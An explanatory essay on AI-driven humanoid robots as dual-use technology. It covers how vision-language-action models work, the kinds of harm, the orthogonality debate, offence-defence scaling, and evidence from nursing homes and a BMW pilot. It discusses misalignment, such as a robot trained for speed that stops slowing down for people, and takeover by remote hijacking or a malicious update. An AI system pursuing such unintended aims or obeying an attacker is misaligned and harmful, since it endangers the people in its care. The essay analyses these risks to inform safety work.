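# The dual-use potential of AI and humanoid robots

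## What are dual-use AI and humanoid robots?

A humanoid robot is a roughly human-shaped machine built to work in places and with tools made for people. For most of their history, these robots followed a fixed programme or a human operator's commands. Since about 2023, developers have been connecting them to AI models related to the ones behind chatbots, so that a person can ask a robot in ordinary words to clear the table and its software can compute the movements. A robot that can do this in an unfamiliar kitchen could also be used there to cause harm, which is why the label "dual-use" fits both the robots and the AI that runs them. One common argument holds that the values built into these systems, and the controls around them, determine whether they help or harm.

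### Two senses of "dual-use"

The term "dual-use" has a narrow meaning and a broad one. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) traces the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which used it in the 1990s to point out that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. People who work on arms control and export control still use the narrow meaning, in which a dual-use item has both civilian and military uses. In the broad sense, a dual-use item has a main purpose that is good, or at least not bad, and a potentially harmful use that its developers did not intend.

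A talking companion robot with no arms or legs is dual-use in the broad sense, because it can keep a lonely man company and can also record his household for a blackmailer. It probably isn't dual-use in the export-control sense, because it has no obvious military use. Being dual-use in the export-control sense doesn't imply harm either. Righetti and Boulanin point out that military use is not automatically misuse, and *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* includes robots that carry blood and medicine to casualties in its list of military robots.

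A humanoid that can lift loads and handle tools plausibly fits both definitions, though that doesn't show how well anyone could adapt one for combat. Righetti and Boulanin choose the broad definition for robotics in general. It also suits humanoids because many of the harms people fear from them, such as a hacked care robot or a home robot that spies on its household, don't involve an army.

### How a humanoid turns a sentence into movement

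A humanoid robot has the same basic parts as any other robot: sensors that measure its surroundings and posture, motors in the joints, a battery, and a control system that determines the next movement. The control system is the part that has changed. In the newest humanoids, it is a vision-language-action model, an AI model that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) defines the term narrowly, excluding systems in which a language model only selects from a set of ready-made skills.

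Developers seldom build such a model from nothing. They take a vision-language model, which has already learned from internet images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them, and train it further on recordings of robots until it puts out actions. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, give the general form, which in simplified notation is

π(A | o), where o = (I, ℓ, q) and A = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

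If someone tells the robot to put the red mug in the dishwasher, I stands for the current camera images, ℓ for the words of the instruction and q for the state of the robot's joints. The policy π uses these to compute A, a short sequence of n future actions that roboticists call an action chunk. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, then takes new images and computes another.

Chunks solve a speed problem, because a large model may produce an answer only a few times a second, while smooth movement needs commands tens of times a second. Some designs also divide the work between two networks. *Robots Need More than VLA and World Models* (2026) describes Nvidia's GR00T N1 as having one module that interprets the scene and the instruction and another that generates the motor actions in real time. The first module passes the second a set of numbers that people can't readily interpret.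 Other developers have the first model output something readable, such as a subtask in words or a path drawn on the image, which a supervisor can at least check.

On a humanoid, a single action is a list of numbers. In *HAF-VLA* (2026), a system for whole-body control, the list has 26 entries: fourteen target positions for the arm joints, two commands for the hands, three for walking velocity, four for the tilt, turn and height of the waist, two for the head, and one that selects a skill mode. The model sets no targets for the leg joints, so lower-level software turns the walking velocity into steps.

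The last stage is old engineering. In the humanoid of *Humanoid Whole-Body Manipulation via Active Spatial Brain and Generalizable Action Cerebellum* (2026), the target poses go to proportional-derivative controllers, which set the torque (the turning force) at each joint. The textbook version is

torque = K₁ × (target angle − actual angle) − K₂ × joint speed

where engineers choose K₁ and K₂. The first term pulls the joint towards its target and the second damps the motion. Nothing in the formula refers to what the hand is holding or who is standing in the way, so any judgement about that has to come earlier, from the model, or from a separate safety device.

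Most of these models also use only current inputs to choose actions. Kadam and Parsa explain that long histories take a lot of computation to process, and that a model trained on them can learn to rely on cues that do not cause the right action. Unless its designers add a memory, such a robot has no record that it has just salted the soup.

Teleoperation, the remote control of a robot by a person, fills several of the gaps. First, it supplies training data. An operator steers the robot through a task repeatedly, and the model learns to reproduce the recorded movements. The company Physical Intelligence trained π0, one of the best-known models, on about 10,000 hours of teleoperated data, according to Kadam and Parsa. Such data is in demand, according to Stanford University's review, because a large language model learns from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas the largest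 robot datasets hold about a million episodes, each a full record of one task. The two counts aren't directly comparable, since an episode contains far more than a token, but somebody had to perform the episodes, while the text was already on the internet.

Human operators also make up for the autonomy a robot lacks. *Embodied AI*, a report from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, warns that the humanoids in polished company videos seldom act on their own in real time. Usually, engineers have scripted the routine or a person is steering. If a maker can steer its robot remotely, someone else might be able to steer it through the same channel.

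### Robots, software agents and embodied AI

AI-driven humanoids are a type of embodied AI, meaning any AI system that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot, car or drone. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) places the field where classical robotics and agentic AI overlap.

A classical robot, such as a welding arm in a car factory, has a strong body but repeats a programmed motion and cannot reason about a change of plan. A software agent can reason and act with some independence, for instance by booking a trip or editing files, but it has no body and can physically injure someone only through another person or device. An AI-driven humanoid combines the agent's flexibility with the arm's ability to exert physical force. A crushed hand cannot be restored the way a deleted file often can be from a backup, and Perlo and colleagues accordingly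 give considerable weight to harms that are immediate and irreversible.

They also admit that "embodied AI" is partly a marketing term, and that roboticists have studied safety for decades. A human shape doesn't determine whether a robot counts as embodied AI. A self-driving car is embodied AI without looking like a person, while a humanoid that a technician steers through every movement has little or no AI. The human shape is useful because stairs, door handles and tools already suit human bodies, as Stanford's review notes, though the review adds that other robots often do repetitive assembly or material handling better.

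### Values, controls and kinds of harm

A system's values are what people have made it pursue, avoid and refuse. The word does not imply that the system has feelings. A household robot's values show in everyday behavior, such as whether its arm stops when a toddler walks under it or whether it hands a kitchen knife to anyone who asks.

Nobody writes all of this down in one place for a vision-language-action model. Some of it comes with the pretrained model, some from the habits of the operators whose movements the robot copies, and some from later training by trial and reward. Kadam and Parsa describe one such training method, RECAP, whose developers tried it on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. On the hardest task, the robot did more than twice as much work in the same time and failed about half as often. That is a large gain, but a score based on finished boxes doesn't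 account for bystanders unless somebody adds them to it.

Controls are the technical and institutional means people use to limit, monitor, correct or stop a system. Examples include a cap on arm speed, an activity log, a stop button and a legal duty to recall faulty machines. Another is least functionality, the design rule that a machine should have only the capabilities its task needs. Under this rule, a robot that loads dishwashers should not be able to unlock the front door. Controls matter most when a system's values are wrong or the wrong person is giving it orders.

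The kinds of harm are easiest to tell apart when the setting stays the same. For example, a robot in a flat is carrying a pan of hot soup to an old woman's table, and the soup scalds her.

If a motor in the robot's wrist fails and the pan drops, that is an accident, because the aims and the orders were both right. A simple misjudgement also counts as an accident. Perlo and colleagues, for example, imagine a humanoid that sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table.

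Misalignment means that a system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. For example, a robot rewarded in training for serving meals on time might learn not to slow down for people, because slowing down lowered its score. It could then rush past someone's chair and spill soup on them, even though it has no mechanical fault.

Misuse is harm that occurs because a person deliberately directs the system to a harmful end. For example, the woman's grandson, who is authorised to give the robot orders, tells it to tip the pan. In a takeover, an unauthorised party gains the power to instruct the robot, such as a stranger who breaks into the manufacturer's servers and gives the same order. Better passwords might have kept the stranger out, but they would not have stopped the grandson. To protect against him, the robot must refuse the order or be physically unable to carry it out.

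Structural risk is the risk of harm from how a technology changes incentives and power, even if no system fails and nobody misuses one. Suppose a care robot serves a woman faultlessly for years, as do its copies in every flat on her street. Cheaper rivals that use robots undercut the local care agency, which lets its human carers go. The manufacturer then triples the subscription, and the residents have nobody else to provide their care.

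*Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, proposed the division into accidents, misuse and structure. It argued that discussions of accidents and misuse look only at the last step before a harm, the system that misbehaved or the person who abused it, and overlook the pressures that led there. Under this division, misalignment would count as a kind of accident and takeover as a kind of misuse. For robots, it seems worth separating misalignment from other accidents and takeover from other misuse, because the remedies differ. Real cases will still overlap. For example, price competition might be the reason the wrist motor was cheap.

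Any of the technical failures can also be a common-mode failure, in which one shared flaw makes many machines fail in the same way at the same time. If a software update causes the wrist fault, every robot of that model in the city could drop its pan on the same evening.

### The machines in late 2026

Research firms differ in their estimates of humanoid robot shipments. Omdia put worldwide shipments in 2025 at around 15,000, according to Chan (2026) in *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*, an Associated Press report on the July 2026 import ban. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) gives over 18,000 for the same year. Shipments have since grown steeply. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026 alone. It counted over 16,000 more in the third quarter, according to *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破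 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家, which brought the total for the first three quarters above 38,000.

Estimates of China's share of the humanoid robot market include about 78%, 85% and 95%, but the lowest measures how many robots Chinese customers bought, not how many Chinese firms made. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) uses IDC data for the first half of 2026 to report both figures: Chinese firms made 95% of the robots, and Chinese customers bought about 78%. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026), which draws on IDC data for the same period, gives only the lower figure in its headline.

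Fortune (2026) attributes the 85% figure to Barclays and applies it to Chinese robots in 2025, which conflicts with IDC's figure of 95% for Chinese vendors that year. Differing definitions may explain part of the gap, since IDC counts humanoids on wheels and a firm that left them out would reach a different total. A third tracker, Smart Analytics Global, has Chinese firms making over 97% of the robots in early 2026 and Chinese customers accounting for over 85% of demand, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. By all three estimates, China makes the great majority of the robots, and the two that track buyers show most of them staying in China.

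Few humanoid robots do ordinary work. IDC found that shows, education, data collection and guided tours accounted for more than 85% of deployments in 2025. Counterpoint found that entertainment and research still accounted for over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, compared with 13% for manufacturing and 5% for warehousing and logistics. IT之家 quotes an associate director at Counterpoint as saying that factory and warehouse use is still at the proof-of-concept stage, and that parks, shops and reception desks are driving growth. MERICS compares China's 12,800 humanoids in 2025 with the 556,000 industrial robots the country made that year. There is even less experience with humanoids in private homes, so most claims about their benefits or dangers there are forecasts.

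The software has advanced quickly on at least two measures that Kadam and Parsa report. The first is the amount of training data. Google's RT-1 learned from about 130,000 episodes in December 2022, π0 from 10,000 hours in 2024, and the more recent LingBot-VLA from about 20,000 hours, with steady gains as the data grew. (Episodes can't be converted to hours, and the survey lists inconsistent units among the field's open problems.) The second is the average score on LIBERO, a set of simulated handling tasks. OpenVLA scored 76.5% in 2024 and 97.1% in 2025 with an improved training recipe. The LIBERO score probably overstates the technology's ability, because Kadam and Parsa also review evidence that some models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene, which happen every day in a home.

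Limited dexterity also holds humanoids back, though it is improving. MERICS reports that Chinese humanoids struggle to assemble cables and insert small parts. It also quotes the founder of UBTech, a leading manufacturer, as saying that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people, and he has no obvious reason to understate the figure. Yet *HuGe* (2026), a paper on humanoid control, reports that recent models can insert connectors, fold clothes and make coffee, all with one or two arms on a fixed base. It now seems harder to do such tasks with a whole body that also has to walk and keep its balance.

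Energy may be one of the more stubborn constraints on humanoid robots. Stanford's review lists inefficiency and short battery life, along with safety, as major barriers to household use. At the Beijing humanoid half-marathon in April 2026, some robots ran faster than people, though only 38% of the teams used fully autonomous navigation. IDC identified batteries that a crew can swap without shutting the robot down as one of the advances at the event.

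## Why would the same capability both help and harm?

The claim that values and controls determine whether AI and humanoid robots help or harm is the conclusion of a short argument:

1. The more a system can do in general, the more useful it is.
2. The more it can do in general, the more harm it could do.
3. A system's capability doesn't determine the ends it serves.
4. So whether it helps or harms depends on its values and on the controls around it.
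5. Values and controls may improve more slowly than capability.

The argument uses "dual-use" in the broad sense, so it applies to a care home as much as to an army. Step 4 is supposed to follow from the steps before it. Step 5 is a separate claim that turns the argument into a warning.

### Capability as an impact multiplier

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND, call robotic capabilities "impact multipliers", a phrase they borrow from OpenAI, which had used it for an AI model's ability to act independently. They argue that as a robot becomes more capable, it becomes both more useful and potentially more harmful, because an attacker can exploit whatever the owner finds useful. They point out that a hacked Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum, can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. An attacker can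 use the vacuum to trip someone, or to spy on the household if the machine has a camera, while a humanoid can also open the medicine cupboard.

This is a claim about the harm a robot could do, which isn't the same as the harm to expect from it. A crude formula separates the two:

expected harm = p × H(c)

Here H(c) is the damage that a robot of capability c could do if something turned it to a harmful end, and p is the probability that something does. If a new model could do twice as much damage but were only a third as likely to be turned to a harmful end, the expected harm would fall by a third. Greater capability can also prevent accidents, since a robot that sees better is less likely to walk into a toddler. Vermeer and colleagues expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most contexts.

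They argue for the multiplier from the nature of the machines and don't measure it, but some measurements exist for AI software. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) found that models that produced better work were also more likely to act harmfully when an attacker steered them. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing what models know about chemical and biological hazards, found that some models' accuracy dropped by about 15 to 17 points between the full set of questions and a narrower subset on enabling knowledge, so a high score in general science overstated what they knew about hazards. The capacity for harm probably rises with general capability, but not proportionally.

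Step 1 also needs qualifying, because general capability widens the range of jobs a machine can do without making it the best at any of them. A dishwasher washes dishes better than a humanoid does. Generality seems most valuable where the jobs are varied and hard to predict, as they are in a home.

### Lifting an 80 kg patient

Suppose a care robot has to move an 80 kg man from his bed to a wheelchair without help. No particular robot on sale is meant here; the point is what the job requires. The man's weight is

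80 kg × 9.8 m/s² ≈ 784 newtons

If the robot holds him with his centre of mass 40 cm in front of its shoulders, the torque on the shoulders is

784 N × 0.4 m ≈ 314 newton-metres

or about 157 for each arm, before adding the weight of the arms or any safety margin. A patient who can stand would take some of the load on his own legs, but a robot that cares for frail people can't rely on that.

| Capability | Why the lift needs it | What else it permits |
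|---|---|---|
| Strength | To take his full weight without dropping him | Carrying him out of a fire; pinning him to the bed |
| Mobility | To reach the bed and carry him to the chair | Fetching a neighbour; following him from room to room |
| Grip | To hold him securely without bruising him | Opening his pill bottle; taking away his phone |

Some uses need a combination of capabilities. The robot needs both grip and mobility to put the phone out of his reach, and it needs the same two to bring him the phone when he has fallen. A ceiling hoist is strong enough to lift him, but it has no hands and moves only along its rail. It could seriously harm him by dropping him or leaving him hanging, but it couldn't do most of what is in the right-hand column.

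Engineers can remove some of the danger without removing the robot's ability to lift. Vermeer and colleagues suggest limits on speed, torque and range of motion, and mention elder-care robots whose grip strength is restricted so they can't pinch the people they lift. Limiting speed is relatively easy because the robot can still lift a person slowly. The energy of a moving body is ½mv², so slowing the arms from 2 metres per second to 0.25 cuts the energy of a collision by a factor of 64.

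A limit on force works less well. The arms together must exert at least 784 newtons to lift the man, and that is enough force to hold him down, however slowly they move. No motor setting permits the lift and rules out the restraint, so either the software or a person watching has to tell them apart.

### Does capability determine its own ends?

Software that helps a drug company avoid toxic molecules can also help it design them. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals showed this while preparing a talk on the misuse of AI in drug discovery for an arms-control conference in Switzerland. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the company took software that penalised toxicity and changed it to reward toxicity instead. Within hours, the software had generated 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic.

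Nobody made any of the molecules. Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi presented the exercise as a warning to their field in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), and Urbina told Chemistry World that the predictions would include false positives. The figure of 40,000 therefore counts predictions, not working poisons. The exercise still supports step 3, because the company could turn its software towards harm without making it more capable. Software like this differs from a robot in that somebody has to act on the list of molecules before it has any effect, whereas a robot's output is already an action.

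In this case, people chose the harmful end, as they do whenever someone misuses a robot or takes it over. Step 3 is then close to obvious, since a strong arm works as well for a thief as for a nurse. The harder case is misalignment, in which the harmful aim is the system's own. It raises the question of whether a very capable system could have a terrible goal or would be too intelligent to have one.

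The best-known answer is the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines it as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and his examples include counting the grains of sand on an island and maximising the number of paperclips.

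Bostrom draws some support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act without a desire. On that view, a machine could learn everything about human suffering and still have no motive to prevent it. Bostrom adds that his thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right, because even if some moral truths motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a system could be a superb planner and still be unable to grasp them. He allows minor exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for a complex goal, and one that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

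In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) object that the usual argument that AI threatens human survival uses "intelligence" in two senses. They find the orthogonality thesis plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach a given goal. But the claim that AI will escape human control assumes general intelligence, the kind humans have, at a higher level. People with general intelligence reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for ethical reasons. Someone brought up to care only about paperclips could come to see that this was absurd, and Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that far exceeds human thinking couldn't do the same.

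In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that an agent needs a standard to judge its goals by, and that the only one it has is its present goal. A machine built to maximise paperclips would decide whether to protect ecosystems instead based on which choice leads to more paperclips, so it would nearly always keep its goal. The exceptions he gives are strategic, such as when a more powerful machine threatens to destroy paperclips unless the first machine changes its goal. He leaves open whether the objection could succeed if moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone's goals are, is correct.

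Häggström's reply is good if the agent has one clear goal, but it isn't obvious that advanced AI will. The dispute matters less for humanoids than it might seem, because a robot can crush a hand without general intelligence. Müller and Cannon accept that badly designed or badly used AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage, which is all step 3 requires.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a newer objection. It argues that the thesis doesn't apply to large language models, because they learn facts and human values together from the same texts. Such a model selects each step of a plan as plausible in its context, so one that plans for a paperclip factory would never suggest human flesh as a raw material. The vision-language-action models that run robots may inherit some of this from their pretrained models.

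"Never" is too strong, however. People also write down cruelty and fraud, and a model that learns human values from text learns those too. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compared models' hazardous biological knowledge with how readily they refused dangerous requests, and its results suggest that the two may be independent. This is some evidence that knowledge alone doesn't produce good behaviour, though refusing requests is only a small part of having good values.

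None of this makes terrible goals likely. Bostrom notes that his thesis concerns logical possibility and that giving a system any particular goal might be hard in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, rightly objects that people defend the modest claim that hostile AI is possible and then reason as if they had shown it was probable. Step 3 establishes that we can't infer good behaviour from high capability, but estimating how often systems will behave badly requires evidence about the systems themselves.

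### Do values and controls decide the outcome, and do they keep up?

If the same capability can help or harm, something else must determine which it does. Values and controls have a large influence, and developers and governments can change them, but step 4 is too strong if it means that nothing else matters. A robot with excellent values can still scald someone if its cheap wrist motor fails. Structural risk is a bigger exception, because the care agency on the old woman's street can close even if every robot there works safely and obediently. The outcome also depends on how well other people can defend themselves.

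The evidence for step 5 is mixed in quality, but most of it suggests that greater capability doesn't bring comparable gains in safety. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tested 15 language models on scenarios about human rights in daily life and scored their answers on capability and avoiding harm. Claude-Opus-4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude-Sonnet-4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Two upgrades within Google's Gemini family added about 0.6 points on capability and at most 0.11 on avoiding harm. No model scored above 3.08 on avoiding harm, while the highest comprehension score was 4.41. A year earlier, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* had also found that the most capable models often had lower safety scores. Both studies compared finished models that answered in text, so they don't establish how quickly safety could improve with more effort from developers,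 or how a robot would behave.

Testing is another weak point. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests generally can't rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, and that developers often discover unexpected ones after release. Robot makers can hardly design controls for abilities they don't know about.

Robots add a difficulty because their software can change much faster than their bodies. Vermeer and colleagues warn that millions of robots could be one software update away from serving an adversary. A helpful update could also give every robot of a model new skills overnight, while the motors, the stop button and the safety law stayed the same. Righetti and Boulanin write that robotics has no specific regulation for dual-use research and little guidance, whereas nuclear and biological research have both.

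The lag isn't inevitable. Vermeer and colleagues point out that the robotics industry is still young, and that changing designs and standards is cheaper now than it will be once robots are widespread. Step 5 is only the claim that values and controls may fall behind, which seems hard to deny on the present evidence.

### "Every tool is dual-use"

A kitchen knife can chop onions or kill someone, and most people still keep one at home. If everything useful is dangerous in the wrong hands, calling humanoid robots dual-use may not distinguish them from other tools.

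Tools differ greatly in how much harm they make possible and how easily, so the dual-use label alone isn't very informative. Righetti and Boulanin ask how mature a technology is, how much expertise someone needs to misuse it, and how far the harm could spread. They rate flight-control software for drones as a higher risk than an open-source surgical robot, because people can misuse the software more directly and on a larger scale. They also describe general-purpose robot models as increasingly "misuse-ready", since a model that already works on many kinds of robot takes less engineering to redirect. In an article for IEEE Spectrum, they argue that harm from open robotics research is probably more likely than harm from nuclear or biological research, because it takes far fewer resources. That comparison is only about likelihood, since a nuclear weapon would do much more damage.

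It also helps to ask what a tool adds to the tools people already have. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) calls this harmful capability uplift and defines it, for AI models, as the advantage a determined user gains over open documents, search engines and ordinary software. The same test applies to robots. A burglar in the old woman's kitchen gains little from her humanoid, because he can pick up the pan of soup himself. A stranger controlling it from another country gains a pair of hands in her kitchen, and perhaps in a thousand others, which a knife couldn't give him. The paper also reports that studies measuring such uplift are scarce even for AI models, so nobody should be very confident about its size for humanoids.

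### Defenders gain the same capabilities

If AI helps a criminal find flaws in a robot's software, it also helps the manufacturer find and fix them, but the two gains may not cancel out. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show why in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* They examine how the offence-defence balance, meaning the relative ease of attack and defence, changes when both sides invest more.

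One of their models concerns zero days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a robot's software has N flaws, the attacker makes enough effort to find A of them, and the defender makes enough to find D. If the two sides search at random and independently, then

expected zero days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds. The rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

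| Flaws each side finds | Expected zero days |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender both search harder for flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because two people who each search a little will mostly find different flaws. With further searching the defender benefits, because they eventually find nearly all the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where armies leave gaps in the line until they are large enough to fill them.

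The pattern holds only if the defender can win wherever it is fully prepared and can prepare everywhere at once. Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If every incoming missile meets one interceptor that works 90% of the time, one missile in ten gets through, so a hundred missiles do ten times the damage of ten. For swarms of drones, Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible but far from certain that defenders could fill the air around a target and gain the advantage. They also think such effects will matter more as AI and robotics develop, because copies of software, and perhaps of some robots, are cheap to add.

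The model is somewhat reassuring about the hacking of household humanoids. If manufacturers and criminals use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours the manufacturer. But the model assumes that no new flaws appear during the search, and every software update can add some. Manufacturers gain a lasting advantage only if they find flaws faster than new ones appear, and even a flaw they have found remains a risk until every robot has received the repair.

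Physical defence is less promising than patching software. A patch closes a flaw on every robot that installs it, but a second humanoid in the flat wouldn't reliably stop the first from hurting someone, and attackers could hijack it too. Defenders gain from the same capabilities as attackers, but the gain may come late and may not protect against the physical harm a humanoid can do.

A shift towards offence does not always make matters worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because they pay for large arsenals and still fight large wars. With a very large offensive advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper. This result concerns states and offers no reassurance about the danger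 a hijacked robot poses to a person alone with it.

### Would specialised machines be enough?

The strongest practical objection is that if danger grows with general capability, people could buy single-purpose machines instead of a humanoid. A hoist can lift a patient, a dispenser can give him his pills and a vacuum can clean his floor. These machines would be less dangerous because they can do little else.

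Vermeer and colleagues consider general-purpose robots riskier than specialised ones and want designers to lean towards specialisation, in line with the principle of least functionality. Specialised machines often do better anyway in many factories and warehouses, so choosing the safer design there may mean giving up little or nothing.

However, specialisation limits the variety of harm a machine can do more than the severity. A specialised machine is safe only if its one ability is fairly harmless, as a vacuum cleaner's is. A self-driving car only drives, but it can kill several people in a second. The drone software that worries Righetti and Boulanin is also specialised.

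The other difficulty is that single-purpose machines leave some tasks undone. Somebody has to put the patient in the hoist's sling, pick up the pill he dropped and notice that he hasn't touched his lunch. A carer does this now, and a humanoid's main attraction is that it might one day do such things without a separate device for each. Vermeer and colleagues concede that there are few, if any, ways to restrict combinations of abilities across the board without an economic cost. The hoist may provide most of the benefit at much less risk in a home with a carer, but very little in a home without one, because the patient can't get into the sling.

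## What good could these systems do, and how strong is the evidence?

The evidence for the benefits of robots is uneven. Economists have measured the effects of simpler robots in nursing homes, and some of the results are encouraging. Much of the evidence on humanoids at work comes from pilot projects, and the companies involved usually report the results themselves. Most claims about humanoids caring for people at home are forecasts.

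### Measured: robots in Japanese nursing homes

*Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) studied 857 Japanese nursing homes in 2017, when 26% had at least one robot. These were devices for particular tasks, not general-purpose humanoids. The most common, in about 15% of homes, were monitors that alert staff when a resident has left the bed or fallen. About 8% of homes had transfer aids, which help a carer move someone from a bed to a wheelchair.

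Comparing homes that have robots with homes that don't could mislead, because a home that can't find staff may be more likely to buy a robot. To get round this, the economists used a government subsidy, which typically paid half the price of a robot, up to about $1,000. Some of Japan's prefectures planned to subsidise many more robots per nursing home than others did. If they had no reason for this that also affected staffing, the subsidy works as an instrumental variable, something that changes who gets robots but affects staffing only through the robots. Leaving out the control variables, the calculation is roughly

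effect of a robot on staffing = (difference in staffing between high- and low-subsidy areas) / (difference in the share of homes with robots)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that high-subsidy areas had 2.6% more staff per home than low-subsidy areas, and that the share of homes with robots was 10 percentage points higher. The estimated effect of adopting robots would be 2.6% / 0.10, or 26% more staff.

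The study's actual estimate was also that homes that adopted robots had about 26% more staff, with 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses. All of the increase was among "non-regular" employees, who have flexible contracts and often work part-time. About a third of all homes reported a problem keeping staff, and those that adopted robots were less likely to report one. Robots had no significant effect on revenue growth.

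The size of the staffing effect is doubtful. The survey didn't record hours, so a home that replaced one full-time carer with two part-timers would appear to have gained staff. Eggleston and colleagues accept that full-time-equivalent staffing may not have changed. A direct comparison that didn't use the subsidy method showed only 3 to 8% more staff. They suggest that this comparison understates the effect because of hiring difficulties. But the subsidy method divides by a fairly small number, so it would magnify any unrelated difference between prefectures. They checked for such differences in local labour markets and found nothing significant. It seems safer to conclude that robots didn't reduce the number of people employed in these homes than that they raised it by a quarter.

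*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024) uses surveys of nursing homes from 2020 and 2022. Homes with robots restrained residents less often and had fewer pressure ulcers, the sores people develop when nobody turns them in bed. *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024), a summary by the American technology think tank ITIF, reports 26% fewer pressure ulcers and 2% higher productivity. These are correlations. The researchers controlled for each home's size and management practices, but well-run homes might still be both quicker to buy robots and better at turning residents.

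The type of robot also matters. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the same economists report that homes with more mobility robots, which help residents move about, had more falls. According to ITIF, homes that used robots had 7% fewer falls at night. Both could be true, since a monitor calls a carer to the bedside, while a mobility robot gets a frail person onto their feet. Even in this fairly benign setting, helping people move more freely may also increase their risk of injury.

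Staff seem to find the robots useful, though perhaps less so than their managers believe. Eggleston and colleagues surveyed more than 700 managers in 2020, and 72% agreed that monitoring robots relieve workers' mental stress. In a separate government survey, 42% of workers who had used such robots said they reduced the psychological burden. The questions weren't identical, so the gap is only suggestive. Earlier research also found that robots create work, because someone has to maintain them and help residents use them.

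The Stanford Emerging Technology Review cites European evidence that workplace accidents and deaths fell substantially in areas that adopted many robots. It attributes such gains to industrial robots taking over jobs like welding and moving heavy materials. Like the nursing-home results, this evidence is for specialised machines, so it doesn't show that a humanoid would do as well.

### Pilots: humanoids in factories

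One of the better-documented humanoid pilots took place at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. According to Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025), it involved two robots and lasted 11 months. Their job was to pick up sheet-metal parts and place them on a fixture, where conventional robot arms welded them.

Most of the performance figures come from the robots' maker, Figure AI. In *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the company claims that the robots ran for more than 1,250 hours, loaded over 90,000 parts and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. The robots had to place each part to within 5 millimetres. The company's targets were 84 seconds for a full cycle of three parts, over 99% of cycles loaded correctly in each shift, and no human interventions. Its account doesn't give the rates the robots achieved,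 and heise's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s* also presents the accuracy and intervention figures as goals.

The totals allow a rough check on speed:

90,000 parts / 1,250 hours = 72 parts an hour = 24 cycles an hour, or one every 150 seconds

That is a little over half the target pace. The running time may include early testing and waiting for the production line, so this figure may understate how fast the robots can work. But the published totals don't show that they kept up with the target.

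Figure AI reports "minimal hardware failures" without giving a number. The forearm, which had to fit three directions of movement into a small space without overheating, failed most often, and the company redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model. BMW Group, the customer, says the pilot showed "measurable added value" and has announced a first deployment of humanoids at a plant in Germany. BMW's decision to use more robots is some evidence that they are useful, though a car maker might also pay to learn about a technology before it is profitable.

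MERICS describes most humanoid deployments in China as small trials of a single task. Kepler Robotics' K2 carries loads of up to 30 kg. UBTech is testing its Walker robots on inspection, sorting and simple assembly in electric-car factories. Its founder rates humanoids as half as efficient as a person. The appliance maker Midea uses a six-armed "humanoid" at its washing-machine plant in Wuxi, which suggests that manufacturers don't always prefer a human shape when they are free to choose.

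These pilots show that humanoids can do some simple, repetitive work in a real factory for months. They provide little evidence on whether the robots are cheaper than the alternatives, and almost none on their use in care.

### Forecasts: shortages, dangerous work and a two-year payback

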